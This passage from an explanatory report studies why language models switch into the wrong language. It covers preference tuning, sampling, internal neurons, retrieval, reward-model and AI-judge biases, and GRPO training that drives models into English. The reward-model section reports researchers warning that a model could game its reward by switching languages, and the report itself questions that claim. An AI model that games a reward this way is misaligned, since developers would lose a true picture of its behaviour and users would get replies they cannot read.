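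At a temperature of 1.2, which makes word choice unusually random, ORPO raised OLMo2-7B's average sentence-level score from 0.30 to 0.988, while DPO raised it to only 0.890. But ordinary supervised tuning on the Korean answers reached 0.992 without any penalty, so for these two models, and for Korean, training on enough good examples worked. ORPO's added term did change the model internally. On answers from a separate dataset, ORPO produced the largest gap in loss between clean and mixed text of all the methods. The extra gap made almost no difference to what the model wrote, which weakens the claim that the missing penalty was the cause.

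Supervised tuning can reduce a model's general ability, but this experiment may have been too narrow to detect the loss. Lee and colleagues checked general ability with a Korean multiple-choice test and saw no significant loss. Choo and colleagues compared several methods on four small models, using a wider set of tests that included mathematics, science questions and instruction following. The table shows their averages, first with English counted as harmless and then with it counted as an error.

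| Training | Answers that pass, English allowed | Task accuracy | Answers that pass, English an error | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |

Supervised tuning nearly eliminated intrusions from third languages, but task accuracy fell by more than seven points. On a test of English arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.4%. Supervised tuning trains a model to imitate everything in the example answers, including their style and any weaknesses in their reasoning, even though only an occasional word needed fixing.

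The supervised row has the same accuracy in both settings, presumably because the same models were scored twice. Supervised tuning uses no definition of a language error, so changing the definition would not change the training. Under the strict rule, these models do worse than the untuned ones, which means more of their answers contained some English. The example answers probably contained English too, and the loss rewarded the models for reproducing it.

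The last row is Choo and colleagues' own method, token-level policy optimization (TLPO), which trains only at the point where the error begins. The model first writes an answer, and the method ignores it if the language is right throughout. Otherwise it finds the first token in the wrong language and takes the 16 tokens that the model considered most likely at that position. It extends each candidate by three tokens, since a single character can take several tokens to write, and checks whether the result is in the wrong language. Each candidate $t_i$ with reward $R(t_i)$ then receives the advantage

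$$A_i = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(t_i)\big(R(t_i) - \mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by probability and $Z$ scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1.

Suppose a position has three candidates: two Arabic words with probabilities of 50% and 20%, and an English word with 30%. If the reward is 1 for an Arabic word and 0 for an English word, the expected reward $\mu$ is 0.7, and the advantages are about 0.36, 0.14 and −0.5. Training pushes the English word down and both Arabic words up, with the two upward pushes in the same 5 to 2 ratio as the Arabic words' probabilities. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so one wrong-language word can lower the advantage of a hundred correct ones.

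TLPO had the highest pass rate in both settings and kept nearly all of the models' accuracy in the first. Treating English as an error lowered accuracy by about two points even with TLPO. Choo and colleagues attribute this drop to suppressing a language in which the models hold much of their knowledge. They also point out that the method needs an error with a clear location, such as a wrong-language word. The problem with an unhelpful answer usually can't be located this way.

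### The moment of the switch

A model that has learned to answer in Arabic may still give some probability to English words, and whether one of them appears depends partly on how the software picks each token. Most chat systems choose at random among the likelier candidates. Two settings control how adventurous the choice is. Temperature, $T$, divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities:

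$$P(v_i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it out. The other setting, $p$, limits the choice to the nucleus, the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the words "the quick brown". The candidates for the next token are "fox" (logit 0.75), "dog" (0.20), "cube" (−0.10), the Chinese word for "fox" (−0.20), and "after" (−0.30). With $T = 1$ and $p = 0.75$, the first four are in the nucleus, and the Chinese word has a 16% chance of appearing. At $T = 0.5$, the first three account for more than 75% of the probability, so the Chinese word cannot appear.

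In one test, Command R answered 15 Chinese prompts with 100 tokens each. Five of the answers contained English, with nine confusion points, the positions where the text first switched. The nucleus held an average of 3.56 tokens at those points, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, averaged 1.228 at those points and 0.356 elsewhere. Outside the confusion points, the answers containing English had slightly lower entropy than the clean answers, so they were not more uncertain overall.

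Nine points from five answers are a very small sample, and the result follows partly from how the comparison was made. The model can only sample its second- or third-ranked token when the top token has less than all the probability, so departures from the top token tend to occur where the model is uncertain, whether or not the language changes. A better test would compare confusion points with equally uncertain points where the model stayed in Chinese. Marchisio and colleagues suspect that such uncertainty arises because the model saw some non-English tokens too rarely in pretraining, which leaves it without a strong candidate in the right language.

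Changing the temperature is a more direct test. In six languages with non-Latin scripts, Command R's word-level pass rate was 97.2% when it always took the most likely token, 96.3% at its default temperature of 0.3, and 86.5% at a temperature of 1, where Japanese and Chinese fell to about 75%. The line-level rate stayed between 96.8% and 98.9% across all the sampling settings tested. Random sampling therefore produces stray words in another language much more readily than whole lines.

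Beam search results show that random choice doesn't explain all wrong-language answers. Beam search follows several possible continuations at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. For Command R, it raised the monolingual word-level rate to as high as 99.0%. But on English prompts that asked for another language, searching ten continuations lowered the line-level rate from 74.1% to 68.4%. If random choice were causing those failures, a more careful search for the most likely answer should have reduced them. The model seems to have often assigned a higher probability to the wrong-language answer.

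In some models, the wrong-language token is often the most likely one. At the confusion points that *Language Confusion Gate* examined in Qwen3-8B, it was the model's first choice 56.74% of the time. Always taking the most likely token therefore reduced the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.2%.

### Inside the network

To find what inside Llama 3 8B makes it switch languages, Nie and colleagues compared it with a version that another researcher had tuned on multilingual conversations. In their first test, they replaced the original model's first wrong-language token with the one the tuned model would have written, then let the original continue. This raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. A single token can thus set the language of much of what follows, because each new token depends on the text so far. The tuned model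 reached 96.8%, however, so in many cases the original soon returned to the wrong language or switched elsewhere in the response.

They then used TunedLens, a tool that translates the network's state at each layer into the tokens the network would predict if it stopped there. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated the top ten predictions, even when the model went on to answer correctly in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese. In the correct answers, tokens in the right language overtook English in the last few layers, but at confusion points this shift did not happen.

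Nie and colleagues scored individual neurons by how much each one raised the log-probability of the token at the confusion point. The most influential neurons were concentrated in the final layers. They then set to zero the 100 neurons whose influence had dropped most in the multilingual sibling (each layer has 14,336). The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%, with only small losses on two tests of language understanding. Japanese and Korean benefited less, reaching about 50% and 40%. Zeroing the 100 neurons that appeared most often among the influential ones had almost no effect.

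This experiment is also good evidence that the model could already write Arabic and Hindi. Switching off neurons adds no knowledge of either language, yet the model wrote far more of both afterwards, so something in its last layers must have been interfering.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for language-specific neurons in a task about antonyms and found a large number spread throughout the model, with no single one controlling the output language. This is compatible with the finding about late neurons, since a hundred of them can change the outcome of a process that involves many more. Both findings show how a finished model produces an English reply, while the tuning data help to explain why the model ended up with neurons that act this way.

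The Qwen team found another bias at the last step. A token's logit is the product of three quantities: the length of the vector that represents the text so far, the length of the token's own vector, and the cosine of the angle between them. A token with a long vector can therefore get the highest logit even if its vector points in a less suitable direction. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from the group that includes Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai.

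The conference poster for *Language Confusion Gate* shows how vector length can affect a Hebrew sentence. Qwen3-8B gave a probability of 26.17% to a Chinese word meaning "even more" and 20.41% to the best Hebrew token. The Chinese word's vector was about one and a half times as long. When the researchers divided out the lengths, the Hebrew token led with 43.75% and no Chinese token remained in the top ten. They acknowledge that length can't explain every error. Latin-script and Chinese tokens both tend to have long vectors, so length doesn't account for confusion between English and Chinese.

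### Blocking the wrong token

The *Language Confusion Gate* is a small network that runs alongside the model and blocks unsuitable tokens as the model writes. It sorts the vocabulary into four groups: Chinese and Japanese characters, Latin letters, symbols, and everything else. At each step it uses the model's final internal state to predict which groups are acceptable. Its training labels come from the model's own top candidates, after correcting for vector length, so it needed no human labels. It acts only when a token from a forbidden group has a real chance of appearing. It never blocks symbols or scripts in the "everything else" group, and it always allows the script of the preceding word.

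With the gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality did not change. By comparison, training the same model with ORPO lowered its score on a multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3%. According to the poster, Qwen uses the gate in production, where it adds about 0.4% overhead to each step.

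The gate also blocks some legitimate English. When annotators had judged an English word in a translation to be natural, the gate allowed it 86.7% of the time. In another test, 38% of the reference translations contained Latin letters. Qwen3-8B used them in 46% of its translations of the same sentences without the gate and in 26% with it.

The gate probably wouldn't help the cook much. It learns from the model's own candidates, and if a model consistently replies in English, most of its candidates will be English from the first word. The method suits a model that usually stays in the right language but sometimes switches to the wrong one.

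### When the documents are in English

A model that normally answers in the right language can still answer in the wrong one when the prompt contains English. Suppose the cook's chatbot searches the web before it replies and finds an English recipe. Fetching relevant documents and adding them to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, translated three question-answering datasets so that they could vary only the language of the documents. With the question, instructions and worked examples all in Chinese, Llama 3 8B answered in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the documents were Chinese and 68.4% when they were English, even though the prompts explicitly stated which language to use.

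With Arabic or Russian documents, the model answered in Chinese in 78% to 80% of cases, and most of the wrong-language answers were still in English, so it was not simply copying the language of the documents. In a few combinations involving Arabic, however, less than a third of the wrong-language answers were English. Worked examples, which had almost eliminated the problem in Command R Base, made it worse in this model. When the answer was supposed to be in Russian, they improved the content but lowered the share of answers in Russian from 99.1% to 89.5%. Li and colleagues think this is because examples lead the model to reason at greater length, which gives it more chances to switch languages.

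They conclude that the model understands the material and fails only when it puts the answer into words. Their figures support part of this. When they translated the wrong-language answers back into Chinese, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 0.086 to 0.135, so some of those answers were evidently right. But the score with Chinese documents had been 0.212, so correcting the language recovered well under half of the loss. Translation may have reduced the overlap somewhat, but the English documents probably also made the questions harder to answer. *MLAIRE* (2026) likewise found that both accuracy and the rate of answering in the right language dropped when it paired non-English questions with English passages of the same meaning.

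Li and colleagues' fix is gentler than the gate. After the first five tokens, it multiplies the logits of tokens in the wanted language by 1.1 and those of other languages by 0.9, leaving digits and punctuation alone. The rule assumes positive logits, because multiplying a negative one by 1.1 makes the token less likely. In the hardest Chinese case, the adjustment raised the share of Chinese answers from 68.4% to 90.6% and improved their content. Allowing only Chinese tokens did worse than no intervention. It shortened the model's reasoning from an average of 104 tokens to 39 and lowered the quality of the answers, perhaps because some useful steps relied on names or terms in English.

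### How much each cause explains

Replies that are entirely in the wrong language, like the cook's, come mainly from the training data. Marchisio and colleagues almost eliminated them by making a tenth of the examples multilingual, without changing the supervised loss. That loss could already penalise an English reply, so the failure counts as misspecification only if the objective is defined broadly enough to include the choice of prompts. On the narrower definition, the model generalised the wrong way because of a gap in the data's coverage.

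The share of wrong-language answers caused by sampling depends on the model and its settings. Always choosing the most likely token would remove about four-fifths of Command R's answers with stray words at a temperature of 1, but about a quarter at its default temperature. For Qwen3-8B, doing so removed less than a tenth of the answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters. Sampling is never the whole cause, because it can pick a wrong-language token only if training has left that token some probability.

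The supervised objective treats a stray English word in an Arabic answer much like an Arabic synonym. But good examples in the right language largely made up for this flaw in Lee and colleagues' experiment, so it is hard to call it the main cause. Preference tuning is a better candidate for misspecification because stray words increased even when half of its data was multilingual. Its loss depends only on how two answers compare. If neither answer contains a stray English word, or both do, the comparison provides almost no information about stray words, and their probability can rise as a side effect of the update's other changes.

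## How reward models and AI judges score a wrong-language answer

Preference tuning can teach a model which language to answer in only if the scores depend on the language of the answer. Suppose a user asks a question in Arabic and gets two replies, one in Arabic and one in English, that are equally good apart from their language. The hypothesis is that reward models and AI judges often fail to score the English reply lower. If so, preference tuning does not discourage the model from answering in English.

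A scorer could ignore language and score the two replies equally, which would leave the model's choice of language to other influences. It could prefer the English reply, which would make the problem worse. Or it could prefer the reply in the user's language, as the developers would want.

### The matched-answer test

To isolate the effect of language, a researcher would keep the question and the content of the answer the same and change only the answer's language. If the question is in Arabic and the scorer gives the Arabic reply a higher score, it might be rewarding the use of the user's language or just Arabic text. The researcher therefore has to repeat the comparison with the question in English.

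| Scorer | Arabic question | English question |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores language | Equal scores | Equal scores |
| Prefers English | English reply scores higher | English reply scores higher |
| Prefers the user's language | Arabic reply scores higher | English reply scores higher |

Real scorers may combine these preferences, and a simplified formula shows how to separate them. Suppose the score of answer $y$ to question $x$ is

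$$r(x,y) = c(x,y) + a_{\ell(x)} + b_{\ell(y)} + m\,\mathbf{1}[\ell(x)=\ell(y)],$$

where $c$ is the score for content, $a$ depends on the question's language, $b$ depends on the answer's language, and $m$ is a bonus for an answer in the same language as the question. Let $D$ be the Arabic reply's score minus the English reply's. Since the content is the same, $c$ and $a$ cancel:

$$D_{\text{Arabic question}} = (b_{\text{ar}} - b_{\text{en}}) + m, \qquad D_{\text{English question}} = (b_{\text{ar}} - b_{\text{en}}) - m.$$

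The matching bonus is half the difference between the two results, and the general preference for Arabic over English is half their sum. If the Arabic reply scores 1 point higher than the English reply on the Arabic question and 3 points lower on the English question, the scorer has a matching bonus of 2 points and a general preference for English of 1 point.

### What AI judges do

In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues used a similar design to test seven judges on 11,478 multiple-choice exam questions in English and 14 other languages, ranging from German to Yoruba. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in a language such as Arabic. They varied the language of the question and which answer was correct, so a judge could not appear to favour English just because the English answers were more often right.

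They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a preference for English of 20 percentage points. It picks the English answer in 90% of the comparisons where that answer is correct and 30% of those where it is wrong, or 60% overall if the two cases are equally common.

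When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, which could reflect a preference for either English or the user's language. The judges differed when the question was in another language. Aya-Expanse-32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, still preferred English answers for almost every language. M-Prometheus-14B, which its developers trained to judge text in many languages, almost always preferred answers in the question's language. Other judges, including Prometheus 2, preferred English for some languages and the question's language for others. Overall, the answer's language affected the verdicts more than the question's language did, usually in favour of English.

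The prompt told the judges to ignore the language of the answers, so the results show a bias that persists despite that instruction. They don't show what a judge would do if the prompt didn't mention language, as in the prompt DeepSeek used to build its training pairs. M-Prometheus also did worse in the study because it preferred answers in the question's language. The study counts that preference as bias, but a developer would want it in training, where it would discourage the cook's English reply.

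Judges may favour English answers because they favour predictable text, and they usually predict English best. The researchers tested this with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. M-Prometheus's preferences correlated only weakly (around −0.3 to −0.4) with the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Adding language to the analysis explained more of the variation in preferences, especially for low-resource languages (those with little training text) such as Yoruba. The improvement was much smaller for Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that noise in their perplexity estimates could exaggerate the share they attribute to language.

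*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no systematic preference for English in 13,408 judgments by four judges on 419 pairs of answers whose relative quality was already known. Most of these judgments do not involve a wrong-language answer. When Yin translated the instruction and both answers into Chinese, or rewrote them in a mixture of Chinese and English, between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts differed from those on the English originals.

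Those changes show that the judges are unstable, but not that they prefer one language. Some of the instability is unrelated to language, since swapping the order of the two answers changed 12.1% of verdicts on average even when everything was in English. Translation errors may also have changed the quality of some answers. When Yin removed 19 items an automatic check had flagged as risky, the range fell slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%.

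A smaller part of the study is closer to the matched-answer test. Yin asked the judges to compare a good English answer with its own Chinese translation and allowed them to call a tie:

| Judge | Tie | Chinese preferred | English preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 15.0% | 2.6% |

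Yin does not state whether the instruction in these comparisons was in English or Chinese, so the judges' slight preference for Chinese could be a preference for the user's language or against it. If the instruction was in one of the two languages, one answer was in the wrong language, and the judges usually rated the two answers as equally good. But the prompt here also ruled out favouring a language unless it was directly relevant, so the ties may partly result from the judges following the prompt.

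The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* had to pick an answer, so even a slight preference could decide a close case, while Yin's judges could call a tie. Yin also tested only Chinese, one of the languages for which the other study found little effect beyond perplexity. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that judges often don't penalise a wrong-language answer when the prompt tells them to ignore language. Neither shows what happens when the prompt asks for a penalty, which a developer could easily add.

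### What reward models do

A conventional reward model has no such prompt to edit, so any preference about language has to come from its training or from the language model underneath. The training pairs may provide very little. If both answers in every pair are in the language of the question, then in the simplified formula

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l).$$

The matching bonus $m$ and any general preference for a language drop out of the loss, so the loss is the same whether $m$ is large, zero or negative. A reward model trained on such pairs may still favour matching answers because of what the underlying model learned in pretraining, but it can fit the preference data without doing so.

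Developers have a practical reason to train reward models on English alone. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2025), Hong, Lee and colleagues machine-translated about 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on the English original and on each translation, then tested them in those four languages. The English-trained models did better on average in every comparison, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points, although the Chinese-trained models were much better at judging ordinary chat in Chinese. Training on English alone therefore gives developers a reward model that is better on average at judging content, but the training data includes no wrong-language answers.

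Standard accuracy tests can also miss a reward model's language preferences. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Lower-resource languages tended to score higher, and the reward models gave English the lowest average score. On safety questions, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked the better answer first 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when the researchers applied the same minimum score to both languages, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. Adding the same bonus to every Ukrainian answer's score helps those answers pass a fixed threshold without changing how they rank against each other.

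The researchers warn that a model in training could learn to earn higher rewards just by changing language. This is possible, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because they changed the language of the question and the answer together and so measured $a$ and $b$ combined. A model in training can't change the user's question, and GRPO compares answers to the same question, so $a$ cancels. Only $b$ could reward a switch, and it would have to outweigh the matching bonus. Even then, these scores would favour a switch to a language like Hindi, so they don't explain the cook's English reply.

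*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models by translating only the answers into another language. It measured each model's confidence in the better of two answers, $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, before and after translation. On ordinary chat, translation significantly reduced this confidence in 22 of the models. This suggests that reward models are worse at telling good answers from bad ones when the answers are in the wrong language. It does not show whether they score wrong-language answers lower, because any penalty would apply to both answers and cancel out in the difference.

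In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues directly tested how models score answers in the wrong language. They took 100 questions for each of three cultures (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and translated good answers into other languages without changing the questions. They also rewrote the answers to get the culture wrong, for example by replacing a description of Chinese collectivism with one of individualism. They tested five conventional reward models and five language models, using the probability each language model gave to an answer as that answer's score.

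The strongest scorers' ratings changed a lot in response to the cultural errors and only slightly in response to the change of language. The weaker scorers' ratings depended more on superficial changes such as language than on the errors. Zhang and colleagues write that a mismatch between the languages of the prompt and the answer "invariably reduces" a reward model's score. This is evidence that reward models, at least, do mark down wrong-language answers.

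One explanation for the penalty on wrong-language answers is that reward models usually learn from prompts and answers in the same language. That can't be the whole explanation, because when both answers in a training pair match the prompt's language, any bonus for matching cancels out of the loss. The penalty more likely comes from the underlying language model. An unfamiliar combination of languages may also lower the score, even if the reward model has learned no rule about language.

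In a second experiment, they scored translations of each answer into ten languages against the original question, using 100 questions per language. They converted each change in score $\Delta$ into a consistency measure, $e^{-k|\Delta|}$, where $k$ is a constant. This measure treats a gain and a loss alike, so a low value doesn't show which language the scorer favours. However, they do report that two reward models built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English and one built on Qwen leaned towards Chinese, which they attribute to the languages that dominated pretraining.

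A reward model can have these leanings and still penalize every mismatch, but the penalty may be too small to keep a model in the right language. For example, the reward model might take 3 points off a Thai reply to an Arabic question and only 1 point off an English reply. The English reply to the cook would then score lower than the same reply in Arabic, but it could still outscore an Arabic reply that explained the arithmetic slightly less well.

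The claim that scorers give little weight to an answer's language is better supported for AI judges than for reward models. In Yin's study, judges usually treated an answer and its translation as equal, though the prompt encouraged this. The only direct test of reward models found a penalty for wrong-language answers, but it used small samples and questions about culture. It is still unknown how often that penalty is large enough to decide between answers of different quality.

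### When a scorer should ignore language

Most of these studies treat sensitivity to language as a defect. Zhang and colleagues call the answer's language a "spurious feature" and want reward models to react less to a mismatch. Their example is a user who doesn't know English well and needs a reply in a different language from the prompt. That is a good reason to judge the answer against the language the user wants rather than the language of the prompt, but not to overlook a switch that nobody requested.

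They also trained language models to write culturally specific criteria before judging, and rewarded them for correct verdicts and useful criteria. The resulting judges reacted more to cultural errors and less to superficial changes, including changes of language. This makes them better for comparing cultural knowledge across languages, but using such a judge to train a chatbot could weaken one of the few pressures against answering the cook in English.

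Ignoring language makes more sense in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), by Yeom, Sok and colleagues, which studies whether language models can judge the factual correctness of their own answers. They used M-Prometheus-14B to score free-text answers from 1 to 5, and their rubric lists "a different answer language" among the things that do not reduce the score. If a model is asked in Hindi for the capital of France and replies correctly in English, marking the reply wrong would treat a language error as a factual error, so Yeom and colleagues recorded language separately.

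The researchers reviewed 972 answers by hand and found that only 61.4% were in the requested language. Another 15.4% were in a different language, and 9.5% mixed languages. Most of the rest, such as single option letters, were too short to classify.

The same rubric would be a poor reward for training a chatbot. A correct answer could earn 5 out of 5 in either English or Arabic, so the reward would omit the language requirement even though the researchers had measured it. The scores would also be less reliable for the answers that most needed correcting. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 81.5% of answers in the requested language, 74.3% of those in another language and 70.2% of those that mixed languages.

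## What happens to language when only correct answers are rewarded

Unlike a reward model or an AI judge, a program that checks only the final number gives the same score whatever language the answer is in. Training with such a program can still change which language a model uses, as the example of a model with only two options shows.

### The two-choice model

Suppose a model receives arithmetic problems in Ukrainian. It solves 80% of them when it reasons in English and 65% when it reasons in Ukrainian, and it chooses English with probability $q$. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the average reward is

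$$J = 0.80q + 0.65(1-q) = 0.65 + 0.15q.$$

More English means more reward. But training adjusts logits, not probabilities, and with two options the gap between the logits is the log-odds of English, $\theta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The slope of the reward in the log-odds is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q) \times 0.15.$$

When the model uses English 5% of the time, the slope is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.15, or about 0.007. At 50% it is 0.0375, more than five times as steep. When the model rarely answers in English, few English answers are rewarded, so training has little to reinforce. If each update is proportional to the slope, raising English use from 5% to 10% takes almost half as much training as raising it from 5% to 50%. A developer who checked the language only early in training could easily conclude that it was stable.

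GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which raises both slopes but leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO in a similar way, as a choice among a few options in which probability shifts towards those with above-average rewards. Real language models choose a language token by token, and their success rates change during training, so the two-choice model can predict the shape of the shift between languages better than its speed.

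### Free to move, or pushed

If the model solved 65% of the problems in either language, the 0.15 would become zero, and so would the slope for every value of $q$. Both versions of the example omit the language requirement from the reward, but the reward discourages Ukrainian only when the success rates are unequal. When they are equal, the language can still change, but the reward favors neither one.

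Even when only correct answers are rewarded, the model's choice of language may still drift. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analysed what GRPO does to several equally correct solutions. Their relative probabilities stay the same on average, but each batch of samples contains slightly more of some solutions than others by chance, and these differences accumulate until a few solutions dominate. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, GRPO converges to a single option with probability 1 if updates are small enough and there is no penalty for diverging from the reference model.

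Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the most common correct solution gains the most from each update, because training samples it most often, so the movement is not purely random. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, probability concentrated on the one that started ahead, or on an arbitrary one when all three started equal. The two papers disagree because they model updates differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar let equally correct answers grow by the same proportion, while Lochab and colleagues give the more frequent answer a larger increase in log-probability.

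On either account, a model that starts mostly in Ukrainian should usually stay in Ukrainian if it works as well as English. An occasional run might switch to English by chance. If run after run moves from mostly Ukrainian to almost entirely English, something other than chance is probably causing the shift.

### The Ukrainian experiment

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports such a switch and calls it cross-lingual collapse. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on their Ukrainian translation of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They rewarded a correct final number regardless of the language of the working. They measured language by removing the mathematical notation and counting the words in each script.

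Training raised accuracy on Ukrainian test problems from 53.8% to 70.9%, but by the end 0.3% of the model's words were Ukrainian and 96.8% were English. Most of the switch to English came between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also jumped. This timing fits the slow start and later acceleration of the two-choice model. In collapsed responses, both the reasoning and the final answer were in English, so a user who read only Ukrainian could follow neither.

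English was the more successful language for this model. Before training, it solved about 80% of the same problems in their original English. A check on a larger model, OLMo 2 7B, supports the idea that the gain came from switching languages. Before training on Chinese problems, that model solved 35.8% of the test problems when it read them in English but not when it read them in Chinese. After training, that share fell to 9.9%, and only 0.3% of the words in its responses to Chinese problems were Chinese. The model had almost stopped reasoning in Chinese, so better Chinese reasoning can't explain much of the improvement.

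The researchers repeated the experiment with three small models and five languages. OLMo 2 1B, trained mainly on English, switched to English in all five. Of the two multilingual models, Llama switched only in Ukrainian and Qwen 2.5 1.5B only in Thai. The researchers attribute the pattern to how much text in each language the models saw in pretraining, but that doesn't explain why the two multilingual models differ.

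The two-choice formula, which the paper does not use, does better. In the table, $q$ is each model's share of English words before training, and the difference in success rates is the gap between the model's accuracy on the English problems and its accuracy on the translated ones.

| Model and language | English words before training | Accuracy gap (points) | $q(1-q)$ × gap | Words in the prompt's language after training |
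|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 16.0% | 26 | 0.035 | 0.3% |
| Qwen, Thai | 9.4% | 37 | 0.032 | 8.3% |
| Llama, Korean | 7.6% | 33 | 0.023 | 82.4% |
| Llama, Chinese | 8.8% | 18 | 0.015 | 94.1% |
| Llama, Thai | 6.1% | 22 | 0.012 | 84.1% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 7.9% | 12 | 0.009 | 92.9% |
| Llama, Japanese | 2.8% | 24 | 0.007 | 96.4% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 1.5% | 38 | 0.006 | 95.8% |
| Qwen, Korean | 1.2% | 35 | 0.004 | 94.3% |
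| Qwen, Ukrainian | 0.7% | 39 | 0.003 | 99.3% |

For OLMo 2 1B, the product ranges from 0.030 to 0.089. All seven runs that switched languages therefore had a product of at least 0.030, and the eight that did not had 0.023 or less. The accuracy gap alone would not have separated the two groups. Qwen had a gap of 39 points in Ukrainian but kept answering in Ukrainian, apparently because it almost never sampled answers in English.

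This is a rough fit, found after the fact. The share of English words only approximates the chance of reasoning in English, since headings such as "Step 1" count towards it. Some of the starting figures are also unreliable. The paper's main results imply that 82.9% of Llama's words were Ukrainian before training, but its appendix implies 97.9%. If the appendix is right, Llama's Ukrainian run started with very little English and is an exception to the pattern.

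### What sets off the switch

Training on harder problems can make a model stop using a language it would otherwise keep. Qwen kept 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on translated GSM8K. When the researchers mixed in more difficult problems, the share fell to 14.5%, and on MATH500, a harder test, it fell to 2.1%. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The researchers attribute the language shift to difficulty widening the gap between the two languages, which makes the slope steeper in the two-choice model.

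*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* found a similar effect of difficulty in a finished model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. From easy to medium problems in Swahili, the consistency of the model's reasoning language fell from 89.9% to 1.9%, and the consistency of its answer language fell from 85.3% to 1.6%. Its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%, even though the problems were harder.

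After supervised fine-tuning on the same mixture of easy and hard Korean problems, with worked solutions in Korean, Qwen still wrote 96.8% of its words in Korean. The problems alone don't cause the switch. Unlike the GRPO reward, the supervised loss depends on the language of the solution. The supervised model scored 30.9% on MATH500, well below the model that had switched to English.

The effect extends beyond mathematics. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, the model trained on the harder mixture used Korean for 23.4% of its words, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on GSM8K alone. The harder-mixture model scored only about two points higher, so the shift to English seems to have carried over to questions where it brought little benefit.

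The sampling temperature during training also matters. Llama collapsed at a temperature of 1, but at 0.8, with the same Ukrainian problems and reward, 81.2% of its words were still Ukrainian. At a lower temperature, the model samples fewer English solutions for GRPO to reinforce. Adding Korean problems to the Ukrainian ones did not help, but adding Korean, Chinese and English ones did.

### Keeping the model in Ukrainian

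The researchers also tried three interventions aimed directly at language. The first adds half the share of Ukrainian words to the reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5 \times (\text{share of Ukrainian words}).$$

In the two-choice model, a bonus of $\lambda$ for Ukrainian changes the slope to $q(1-q)(0.15 - \lambda)$. The push towards English reverses once the bonus exceeds 0.15, the difference in success rates, so a bonus of 0.5 is more than enough. Another version adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian and the response is longer than ten words. The last intervention discards any response that is at least half English and samples again until the group is full, without changing the reward.

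| Training of Llama on Ukrainian problems | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| With a reward for the share of Ukrainian | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| With a bonus for mostly Ukrainian text | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| With mostly English responses discarded | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Problems in four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% |

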